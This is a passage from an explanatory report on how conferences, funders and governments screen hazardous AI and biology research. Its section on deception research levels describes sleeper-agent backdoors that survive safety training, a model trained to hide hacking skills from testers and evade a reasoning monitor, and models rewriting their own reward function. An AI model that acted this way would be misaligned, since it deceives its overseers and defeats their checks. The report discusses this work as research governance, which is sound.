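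The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, adds a sorting step between the flag and the full review. Its ethics chairs reported in *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) that 391 papers had flags and 75 needed a full review. Of the 56 papers with a reported verdict, only one had no issue. The rest included 27 with major issues and four that the reviewers wanted to reject. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* also require reviewers to justify every flag in writing. Sorting the flags saves the experts from reading many harmless papers, but it can't help with a dangerous paper that nobody flags.

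### Two committees, one paper

The 2021 experiment repeated one from 2014. In each, two committees independently judged the scientific merit of the same papers, not their hazards, and recommended whether to accept them.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
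| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) found that about half of the accepted papers would have been replaced by others if a different committee had made the selection. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the 2014 experiment, but committees were about as consistent as before. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organisers of that experiment attributed the disagreement to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments.

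The 23% from this experiment doesn't apply to judgments of hazard. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so its committees have to choose among many papers of similar quality. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about the split cases they had handled, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. A hazard screen has no quota, and most AI papers are far from its threshold. Two committees might also easily agree that a paper with instructions for making a nerve agent is hazardous, even if they disagreed about the quality of its statistics.

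The experiments show that qualified reviewers can miss serious problems in a paper. In some cases where the two committees disagreed, one had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and reviewers could miss a hazard too. The committees also did badly at picking out the rare outstanding papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention, the conference's highest honours, and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, barely more than chance would produce. Hazardous papers are also rare, though a dangerous result may be easier to recognise than a brilliant one.

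The ethics flags are better evidence, because they come from the same committees and the same 882 papers. The committees' alpha was about 0.35 for merit and 0.11 for the flags. Part of that gap may come from effort. Reviewers had to judge every paper's merit, and authors argued with them about it, but reviewers could leave the ethics box empty without explaining why.

### Acknowledging a danger and acting on it

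A checklist could still be useful if it led authors to reduce the harm their work might do. Research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks in tests provides some evidence on this. Anyone who obtains one of these agents could aim it at a real target, so the authors have an obvious reason to think about misuse.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined what 54 such papers reported about ethics. They found that 57% acknowledged dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure against misuse by others, such as restricting access to the software or giving defenders specific advice. If general security tips count, 31% offered defenders some help. By contrast, 91% described precautions that kept the experiment itself under control.

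The audit can't show whether checklists work, because most of the 54 papers are older than the ethics requirements that six major computer-security conferences had in place for 2026. The results show roughly what authors did before those requirements, and someone would have to repeat the audit on later papers to see what changed. Happe and Cito could also count only what the papers reported, so an author who warned a software company but didn't mention it in the paper would look the same as one who did nothing.

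The audit is more useful for judging how to word a checklist. Twenty-four of the papers discussed both good and bad effects, which is all that NeurIPS's question requires, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure. At least 16 papers therefore qualified for a yes without reporting a countermeasure. USENIX Security, one of the six conferences, now requires authors to describe their precautions or list the risks they have left unaddressed. Reviewers can check for such a list almost mechanically, though they still need judgment to decide whether the precautions are any good. Two of the other conferences explain what they want in only a sentence or two.

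Even a well-worded form may not save reviewers much reading. NeurIPS authors must point to the passages that support their checklist answers, but in 2021 ethics reviewers found that they often had to read the whole paper to judge whether its authors had thought seriously about harm.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review begins before the research starts. Under US rules, ordinary university ethics boards should protect research participants but should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge the research produces. An AI project that uses no human subjects may therefore never go before an ethics board, regardless of the effects its results could have.

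The review covers grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants submit a short statement describing the main risks to society and what they will do about them. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a panel, whose members come from fields such as computer science, philosophy, history and medicine. Over one or two weeks, the panel suggests risks the researchers have missed and asks for better precautions, and the researchers answer in writing. The institute releases the money after the panel makes a recommendation.

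The only fixed rule is that researchers must complete the review before they receive any money. Everything else is left to discretion. The panel's verdict is formally advisory. If the panel decides that the precautions can't justify the risk, it tells the funder, which makes the decision. But researchers waiting for a grant have a strong reason to reply to the panel, unlike the NeurIPS authors who left more than two-thirds of their ethics reviews unanswered.

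In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed who responded, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 95% confidence intervals (37% to 77% and 87% to 100%, respectively) imply about 26 respondents. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, said in a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape. But the people running the review helped evaluate it, and the respondents might well want another grant from the same institute. The survey also had no comparison group, so some projects might have changed without the review.

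By November 2024, Bernstein and colleagues had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in funding, according to their letter to NSF (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. They did not report how many projects the panel had opposed or how many had lost their funding.

One project aimed to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this wasn't enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel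 for more help. The panel then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

A NeurIPS reviewer might have flagged the same work, but only after the researchers had built the tool. An ethics reviewer could then suggest a warning in the paper or limits on releasing the code. The Stanford panel reviewed the project earlier, when it could still change what the team built, but it had to guess how well the tool would work.

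Stanford's panel also raised misuse about a hundred times as often as NeurIPS reviewers flagged inappropriate applications in 2023. The difference doesn't measure how dangerous the projects are, because every Stanford applicant has to look for risks, while NeurIPS reviewers report only the problems they consider serious enough. A concern that comes up in 61% of projects does little to identify the dangerous ones. It is more useful for starting a discussion about how to make each project safer, which is the panel's main purpose.

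### What closer attention costs

Neither organisation appears to have published a cost per project, but Stanford's can be roughly estimated. If three panel members and one administrator each spent two hours on a proposal, the review would take eight hours. At $150 an hour, it would cost $1,200, about 0.3% of the average funding per reviewed proposal, which is roughly $420,000. If 58% of the projects changed as a result, the reviews would take about 14 hours of staff time per changed project, or about 22 hours at 37%, the bottom of the survey's range. The review seems cheap if the changes are real improvements, but the survey did not measure whether they were.

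If each NeurIPS ethics review in 2021 also took two hours, the 452 reviews took about 900 hours, or an average of six minutes per submission. NeurIPS could not easily bring the attention it gives each paper closer to Stanford's level. In 2026 it asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. At that limit, giving every paper submitted in 2025 two ethics reviews would have required 8,630 reviewers, but only 396 people volunteered in 2023. Reviewing only the 5,290 accepted papers would still have required more than 2,100 reviewers.

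Stanford has avoided this problem partly by staying small. David Magnus, another founder, called scale the biggest challenge and said it was one thing to review 35 or 40 proposals and "quite another to do 400 or 4,000." Judging merit first also helps, because a panel that reads only likely winners can skip most applications. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 272 teams applied in the 2026 round and 29 won grants, so such a panel could skip about nine in ten. The rejected teams can take their projects to a funder that doesn't ask about misuse.

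Stanford's panel members know whose work they are reading and may work down the corridor from the applicants. This probably makes it easier to get a frank answer about a half-formed idea, but harder to oppose a colleague's grant. NeurIPS's anonymous review gives some protection against favouritism. But rejecting a paper doesn't keep it from the public, because authors can post it online themselves. Happe and Cito had to run a second search for their audit because so many papers on offensive agents exist only as preprints, which no conference has reviewed.

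## Proposed written criteria for AI research

NeurIPS committees that read the same papers seldom flagged the same ones. Several groups have tried to improve on this by specifying in advance which AI research needs a closer look. Pannu and colleagues did this for biological models by listing dangerous capabilities. Others have written criteria for research on deceptive AI and for AI papers in general, and the Chinese government has issued a binding list.

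### Four levels for research on deceptive AI

Safety researchers sometimes train models to deceive so that they can learn how to detect deceptive ones. The EU's AI Act bans certain deceptive systems from the market but exempts research on them. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (April 2026), Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule of the University of Idaho propose filling that gap with four "Deception Research Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

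An assessor first decides whether the system deceives. Under the proposed definition, a system deceives if it intentionally leads someone to accept a false claim that the system does not treat as true. "Intentionally" refers to design, so causing the false belief has to be the reason the system works as it does. Misleading someone with true statements counts as deception, but an honest error doesn't.

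The assessor then scores the project from 1 to 4 on each of five questions about what could happen if someone misused the work. The questions cover how many of five ethical principles (such as autonomy and justice) the misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to undo, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. For the number of people, for example, 1 means an individual, 3 a community or online platform, and 4 a whole society. The highest of the five scores sets the project's level, and each level adds duties to those of the levels below.

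| Level | Research it covers | Added duties | An example the authors graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal harm; participants soon learn of the deception | Ordinary ethics approval; a written account of the deceptive mechanism | A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker |
| 2 | Recoverable harm in a limited setting | A separate code store with access logs; only general descriptions of the method in print; a discussion of misuse in every paper | Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy |
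| 3 | Significant or lasting harm; a method that others could directly reuse at scale | Ways to detect and counter the deception; registration with a review body; behaviour logs and automatic shutdown; outside review before publication | "Sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears |
| 4 | Irreversible harm, or a system designed to evade detection | Full methods only for vetted staff; notice to the government; an outside security audit; redacted publication and a watch for misuse afterwards | An AI lobbyist that hides who benefits from its amendments to real bills |

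A written rule sets a study's level by its highest score, which is meant to stop several low scores from hiding one serious danger. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give users insecure code without warning them, and found that it then misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Their study scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so the rule places it at level 3, although its average is 2.

Assessors assign the scores by applying a standard, and the rule magnifies small disagreements about them. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every question, and each assessor has an independent 10% chance of giving it a 3 on each question. Two assessors will agree on a given question 82% of the time. But each has a 41% chance of putting the project at level 3, so they will agree on the level only about 52% of the time.

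### Two projects near a boundary

Suppose a university team trains a shopping assistant to steer customers away from cheaper products, so that it can build a detector for such assistants. Other AI models play the customers, but the catalogue comes from a real shop. Meanwhile, a safety team trains a model to hide its hacking skills from testers unless they type a password. The team then trains it against a monitor that reads its reasoning, to see how long the monitor keeps working. Two careful readers could score the projects like this:

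| | Shopping assistant, reader A | Shopping assistant, reader B | Hidden hacking skills, reader A | Hidden hacking skills, reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles violated | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| People affected | 2 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The readers disagree about one score in each project. On the shopping assistant, reader A considers what the team built, a model tied to one catalogue. The authors gave Cicero a 2 partly because someone would have to rebuild much of it to use it elsewhere. Reader B considers what a large retailer could do with the same training method. The authors reasoned similarly when they gave sleeper agents a 3 because a hidden trigger could affect everyone on a platform. For borderline cases, the authors suggest asking whether the system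 works on artificial or real-world materials, but the shopping assistant involves both, since its customers are artificial and its catalogue is real.

For the hidden hacking skills, reader A uses the sleeper agents study as a precedent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in that study that standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and the proposal gives it a 3 for difficulty of undoing. Reader B uses a study by Carson Denison and colleagues, in which models that had learned to flatter users sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. The proposal gives that study a 4 because the model had tampered with the means of correcting it. A model that learns to fool its monitor resembles both cases. If reader B is right, the team must notify the government and pay for a security audit before publishing a fairly ordinary safety experiment.

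The level descriptions are also inconclusive. They put systems "designed or optimized to evade detection" at level 4, but the scoring table has no row for evasion. Read literally, that description fits Hubinger's level 3 study better than Denison's level 4 study, because Hubinger's team deliberately trained its models to hide from safety training, while Denison's models began hiding their tampering without being trained to.

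The authors also graded their own work, a game character that infers what a player wants and then misleads them. They gave it 2 on every question, reasoning that the character itself was tied to its game. But they also wrote that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", and a directly transferable method is a mark of level 3. They may be right about the character, but they graded the AI lobbyist instead by what a reader could do with the published method. Researchers who grade themselves will often find a reasonable argument for the lower level.

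Even when readers agree on a level, they can disagree about what it requires. Level 3 requires researchers to develop ways to detect and counter any deception they create. Hubinger's team tested three countermeasures and reported that all of them failed, which was the paper's most useful result. A lenient reviewer would accept those tests, but a strict one might have blocked the paper until someone found a countermeasure that worked. The proposal acknowledges that it asks for something the field doesn't yet know how to do.

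### Criteria for papers and for grants

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, made six recommendations for AI research of every kind in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Researchers should report the likely consequences of their work and discuss them openly. Research leaders should review projects earlier and praise people who identify harms. Conferences should ask peer reviewers whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should have a separate panel decide whether a paper is too risky to publish. If listing risks could get a paper rejected, its authors would have a reason to list fewer.

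The Partnership also raised the idea of making authors report any edits their employer required. Such a rule would have exposed the changes that Reuters found in Google's papers.

Discussing consequences may prompt authors to give general advice but not concrete countermeasures. In the papers that Happe and Cito audited, authors who acknowledged dual use were more likely than others to offer defenders at least general advice (52% versus 9%), but not clearly more likely to report a concrete countermeasure.

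The Partnership, too, suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, but it produced only an incomplete list of six warning signs. They include making some activity vastly more scalable, impersonating people, and departing radically from common AI designs. The shopping assistant would probably match the scalability sign, but the model with hidden hacking skills doesn't clearly match any of them.

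In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that precautions have to start early in the research because AI is hard to govern. He discusses checklists, preregistration (recording a plan before the work begins) and research ethics committees. The committees are the weakest of the three, at least as they now work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* concludes that traditional research governance often fails to address the problems AI research raises.

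The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has written a more detailed procedure for funders of biology research. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* has three steps, which funders apply only to proposals that have already passed scientific review.

The first step is a rapid screening, in which the funder asks whether the project involves a pathogen known to be able to cause an epidemic, a change that could help an agent do large-scale harm, or an agent whose danger is unknown. If all three answers are no, the usual safety checks are enough. If any answer is yes, the second step is a detailed assessment of how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether a safer experiment could bring the same benefit. In the third step, the funder decides on precautions, such as a plan to pause work and report any unexpectedly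 dangerous result.

Suppose a funder shortlists 1,000 proposals, spends 15 minutes on each rapid screening and 20 hours on each detailed assessment, and sends 8% on to the second step. That takes 1,850 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to assess every proposal in detail. But a hazard missed in the rapid screening never reaches detailed assessment. The question about unknown agents reduces this risk, because the funder treats ignorance as a reason for review. An AI version could do the same for models whose abilities nobody has tested, though a great many projects would meet that criterion.

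AI researchers can borrow only the structure of NTI's guidance. Funders using it first check whether a project takes place entirely on computers and, if so, use whatever other guidelines they have. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical organisms, and promises a separate framework for it.

### What anyone has adopted or tested

Nobody appears to have measured whether independent reviewers using any of these proposals would reach the same verdicts. Starace and colleagues come closest. They scored eight published studies and their own project, but did all the scoring themselves. They also found afterwards that in borderline cases two assessors had each used a consideration missing from the scoring table, which one called transferability and the other called the probability of real-world harm. They propose the levels for voluntary use and want independent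 researchers to test them. No institution appears to have adopted the levels.

Some of the Partnership's recommendations are in use, but it deserves little credit for this because NeurIPS had introduced its impact statements, ethics reviews and checklist before the Partnership published. The risk levels were never developed beyond the list of warning signs. There is no evidence that anyone has adopted or tested Brenneis's proposals as a package.

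NTI has more institutional support. The vaccine funder CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio have signed NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*. They promised to review proposals for biosecurity before funding them, but not to use this guidance. CEPI's *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* announces its first biosecurity policy, in support of the compact, but does not show that CEPI's staff follow the three steps.

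China has gone furthest. On 3 April 2026 ten government agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation. The measures name three kinds of AI development that need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that integrate people with machines and significantly affect behaviour, emotions or health
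- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

An institution's own ethics committee, or a service centre it hires, reviews the project first. If it approves a listed project, a group of experts organised by the government has 30 days to examine the approval. The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion, but the measures don't specify whether it may disagree with them. It must normally check on a listed project at least every six months, compared with every twelve for other projects. Projects can skip the expert review if they already need a government registration or licence that includes ethical requirements.

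Neither the shopping assistant nor the model with hidden hacking skills clearly belongs on the Chinese list. The government does not appear to have published how many projects the experts have examined or stopped.

### Lists that show attackers where to look

Publishing criteria for dangerous research could itself be dangerous. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that draws attention to a harmful idea, including among people who hadn't realised it could help them. In *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 forum discussion about screening preprints, a commenter warned that specific public criteria could hand less sophisticated attackers "a curated list of topics/papers/ideas thought by experts to be dangerous". The commenter thought that screeners could manage this risk and that the benefits outweighed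 it.

The risk depends on how detailed the criteria are. Work that makes a pathogen more transmissible has been on a public list since 2004, and an attacker learns nothing from seeing it there. Worked examples reveal more. Starace and colleagues explain that a malicious user could apply the AI lobbyist's method without modifying it, which such a user would want to know. The lobbyist paper was already public, so this explanation probably did little harm, but an institution that graded unpublished work would have to keep its examples private.

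One reply is to publish the broad categories and put the thresholds and examples in a confidential annex. The Partnership on AI similarly suggests that authors give reviewers a full account of a paper's risks and redact parts of it before publication. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) suggests that developers could report only that a model has passed a certain danger threshold, and set the threshold high enough to avoid giving away details.

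A participant in the forum discussion cited a proposal by Kevin Esvelt of MIT for DNA suppliers to check orders against an encrypted database of dangerous sequences. Software can do this because a DNA order is a string of letters, but a person who knows what is in the annex has to screen a research proposal, so its contents can't be kept as secret.

A confidential annex also removes one of the main benefits of written rules, because researchers can't check their plans against criteria they can't see. Bad criteria can also survive longer in secret, as Google's list of sensitive topics did until someone leaked it. Giving an outside auditor access would help with bad criteria but wouldn't help researchers plan their experiments. Drafters therefore have good reason to keep the annex short.

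### Criteria that go out of date

In 2021 the Partnership's examples were mostly about facial recognition, fake videos and offensive chatbots, which may be why its warning signs are so poorly suited to a model that fools its testers. Five years later, there is a separate grading scheme for such models.

The Chinese list hardly changed in three years, although AI changed enormously in that time. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, issued in 2023, already covered opinion-shaping models and highly autonomous decision systems, and according to Geopolitechs the earlier list also included human-machine integration. The government promises to adjust the list "as needed", which allows officials to wait until someone persuades them of a need. A fixed revision date would at least require them to review the list.

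Drafters can also choose criteria that are slow to go out of date. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) proposes considering how large and imminent the harm is, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and how aware others are of the danger. These questions are still sensible in 2026, although a new tool can quickly reduce the skill needed. Harm-based criteria stay useful longer than criteria based on techniques, but they require more judgment from reviewers.

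Revising the criteria doesn't update the grades that reviewers have already given. Starace and colleagues note that a level 2 project might deserve level 3 once newer systems make its method easier to reuse, but they don't settle what should prompt a new grade or who should notice. An institution could make every grade expire after a year. It should then protect researchers who are in the middle of a project, for example with advance notice like the kind Canada promises before it changes its lists.

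### Rewording a project

A researcher can try to avoid review by describing the same work in different words, but this is harder when criteria are based on what a system can do than when they are based on topic or purpose. Under the deception levels, it doesn't matter that Meta's team wanted Cicero to be "largely honest", or that the Liar's Poker team never called its program a deceptive agent. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that a focus on researchers' intentions overlooks the harm caused when others repurpose their work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than restricting whole fields.

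Capability criteria work less well before anyone has built the system. Meta's researchers didn't expect Cicero to deceive, and Starace and colleagues admit that an assessor applying their levels in advance would not have flagged it.

A team can also change the design instead of the description. Suppose the shopping team removes competitors' prices from the assistant's data and trains it to tell customers that its product is the cheapest. In their appendix, Starace and colleagues specify that a deceptive system would behave differently if its claim were true. This assistant would behave the same, because it can't tell whether the claim is true. In their main text, though, they hold developers responsible for a system that promotes a claim without any record that it is true. Readers could therefore disagree about whether to exempt the project or grade it, though customers would overpay in either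 case.

Honest researchers have reasons to play down danger too. The Partnership expects papers that make a bigger contribution to discuss risk more, and it acknowledges that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the work. Authors may also fear, it says, that a rival will publish first during a long review. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI companies store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamp could settle who was first, so authors would lose less by waiting. Preregistration could help reviewers catch rewording by letting them compare the dated plan with the finished paper.

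Researchers also have less reason to disguise a project if matching the criteria only triggers a review. NTI's rapid screening and the Chinese list both work this way, whereas the 2026 US biology policy bans whatever meets its definition. Starace and colleagues attach automatic duties to each level, but they want university ethics boards to treat the level as one input to their own judgment. Drafters can use broad wording that is hard to get around if the worst immediate result is a few weeks' delay.

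The final decision then depends on the experts' discretion, and broad wording gives them many papers to review. If a list of triggers had caught 10% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, ethics reviewers would have received about 2,160 papers, more than four times as many as the conference flagged in 2023.

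## Formulas and language models in place of reviewers

If broad criteria would send experts more papers than they can read, an institution could use a formula or a language model to screen some of them. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment in well over a hundred studies, and the experts have seldom done better. Language models are much newer to research screening, and there is little evidence on how well they do it.

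### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting what someone would do, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would pass a course. In the first, a professional considered everything known about the person and made a judgment. In the second, a clerk entered a few facts into a formula or looked them up in a table. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the professional or better.

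William Grove, David Zald and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On their scale, an effect size of 0.1 is roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas did better by at least that much in 63 studies and experts in 8, and the other 65 were close to ties. The average effect was about 0.12 in the formulas' favour. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. The formulas' advantage is modest, but even a formula that only ties with experts would help an office with thousands of cases, because it costs almost nothing to run.

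In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a simple formula can often predict outcomes better than experts. The formula puts a few relevant factors on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights. Dawes compared methods by the correlation between their predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

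| Prediction | People's own judgment | A formula that imitates those people | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The middle column helps to explain why formulas tend to outperform judges. Researchers built those formulas from the judges' own past decisions, so they contained no knowledge that the judges lacked. The formulas did better because their weights stayed the same from case to case, while a person's weights shift with fatigue, mood and the previous case. The last column suggests that the exact weights matter little as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them.

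Meehl allowed an exception for decisive facts that a formula omits because they are too rare to show up in the data. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a reviewer screening research might happen to know that a harmless-looking method also works on smallpox.

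But experts find too many reasons to overrule a formula. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when experts are allowed to do so, they introduce more errors than they correct. A cautious institution could let reviewers add a flag because of an unusual fact but require a second opinion before they remove one. Their mistakes would then mostly be false alarms, which take time but don't let dangerous research through.

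### No outcomes to learn from

The researchers in these studies eventually found out who reoffended and who failed the course, so they could choose the factors, set the weights and count the errors. Hazard screeners almost never learn how their decisions turned out. Fourteen years after the bird flu papers, nobody can say whether publishing them was a mistake. Even an equal-weights formula requires someone to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and in research this can be unclear. For example, a detailed description of an attack helps both attackers and defenders.

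The consistency of formulas does carry over to screening AI research. An institution could work out which features of past projects predicted a panel's verdicts, then apply the resulting formula to new projects. That would remove much of the luck in who reads a paper. This luck was considerable at NeurIPS, where paired committees shared only three of their ethics flags. The formula would also copy any blind spot the panel's members had in common, and nobody would notice, because the formula's verdicts would match the panel's.

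Some kinds of screening have outcomes that could be used to build a formula. Laboratories record infections and spills, and investigators sometimes discover that a grant applicant hid a foreign post. If NIH goes ahead with its plan to make institutions post every incident report, researchers could test whether a simple score predicts accidents better than a biosafety committee does. Deliberate misuse is too rare and too well hidden for such a test. The technology also changes quickly, so a formula fitted to the virology of 2011 would not help reviewers assess a protein-design model.

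### Screening 52,713 preprints

A language model can read a paper and answer questions about it, which a formula can't. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used one to look for dual-use research among 52,713 English-language preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They worked only from titles and abstracts.

They began with a keyword search, using terms from the 2024 US biology policy and the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for biological and chemical weapons. The search kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The terms include ricin, sarin and the Ebola virus, but also "Influenza A virus" and "Enterovirus". Enteroviruses include the usual causes of the common cold, so the search would also keep a good deal of ordinary virology.

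The researchers then gave the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these papers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They prompted it to act as a biosecurity expert and score each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria describe dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen more deadly. Three concern potential pandemic pathogens, and five concern technical detail, such as methods for growing an agent. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers averaged the three scores for each criterion and flagged a paper if any average reached 3.

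Sharma and colleagues flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. To illustrate what the method picks up, they also applied it to a study of how a bat coronavirus related to the COVID-19 virus enters human cells, copies itself there and evades their defences. The study scored above 3 for altered host range, altered tissue range and pandemic potential. They describe its goal as legitimate, and a journal published the study in April 2026.

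At the same rate, the full set of 2,361 papers would produce about 550 flags in two years, or about five a week. An expert who spent two hours on each would need less than a day and a half a week. Spending two hours on every preprint, at about 500 a week, would take about 25 people working full-time. A preprint server could therefore easily follow up the flags, provided they are worth the time.

### What a flag tells the reviewer

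Nobody knows how many of the 232 flagged papers, or of the 768 that passed, an expert would call hazardous. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation and describe the scores as "algorithmic consensus". Hazardous papers are probably so rare that most flags would be false even if the model were good at spotting hazardous ones, as in the invented example of 10,000 projects.

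The researchers also scored 500 random preprints that the keyword search had discarded and another 500 from arXiv, a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Both groups averaged close to zero across the 17 criteria. That is good evidence that the screen doesn't flag irrelevant papers, but testing whether it catches hazards would require papers that experts had already judged hazardous. The sample of discarded papers is also small. Even if all 500 were harmless, up to about 0.6% of the papers the search discarded, or about 300, could still be hazardous.

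The criteria can easily flag harmless work. One criterion covers any research involving a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, so a survey of COVID-19 vaccination could score highly without containing anything dangerous. About 82 of the 232 papers reached the threshold only on the three pandemic criteria, according to the reported overlaps.

The worked example in the prompts has a similar problem. It uses a study of how H5N1 viruses from a person, a cow and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. The sample answer gives the study 3 for "enhancement", enough to flag it, on the grounds that differences in transmission imply a potential to adapt. Judging by its title, though, the study compared existing viruses and didn't make any of them more dangerous.

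Scores also varied between repeated runs. Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. No criterion met the higher threshold, and eight met the lower one, one of them only after rounding. The lowest values were for ways of synthesising or acquiring an agent (0.33) and details useful for turning it into a weapon (0.40), which may be what a security reviewer most wants to know. Abstracts probably contain such details so seldom that one stray score can lower the alpha considerably. The final score is also an average of three runs, which makes it steadier than the score from any single run.

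The paper's labels for the dangerous outcomes are inconsistent, so it is hard to tell which outcomes the model scored consistently. In the first figure, criterion D6 is altered tissue tropism, meaning a change in which tissues a pathogen infects. In the reliability table, D6 is immune evasion, with an alpha of 0.76. "Weaponisation" is D8 in the figure and D9 in the table, so its alpha could be 0.53 or 0.67. The prompts match the figure, so the table's labels are probably wrong. According to the table, a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.67 on ten criteria, but only five of its listed values are that high.

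A bigger problem is that the two models applied the same written criteria with very different severity. GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average score of 1.16, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.19, though each model was moderately consistent with itself. A threshold of 3 therefore means little unless the institution also specifies the model, because the choice of model largely determines how many papers are flagged. Authors can also learn to write abstracts that are less likely to be flagged, as they can with any screen whose workings they know.

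These errors matter less for some purposes. Sharma and colleagues suggest using the screen to leave papers out of the training data for scientific language models, so that the models don't learn dangerous knowledge. If the screen wrongly excludes a paper on vaccination, the model loses a little knowledge, which is less serious than the damage a wrong accusation could do to the author's career. They also propose that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should read first. This seems a sensible first use, because a committee that still reads everything loses only time if the order is wrong.

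### Can models judge safety proposals?

Sharma and colleagues didn't compare their model with people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) made such a comparison in *TASTE*, which tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The test is about research quality and doesn't directly measure danger, since an excellent proposal can still be hazardous. But it shows how models and experts compare when there is no correct answer to look up.

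Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. At first their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in after the discussion.

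Baig and colleagues also sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A conversation is less likely to settle these differences, and reviewers of hazardous research are likely to have similar ones.

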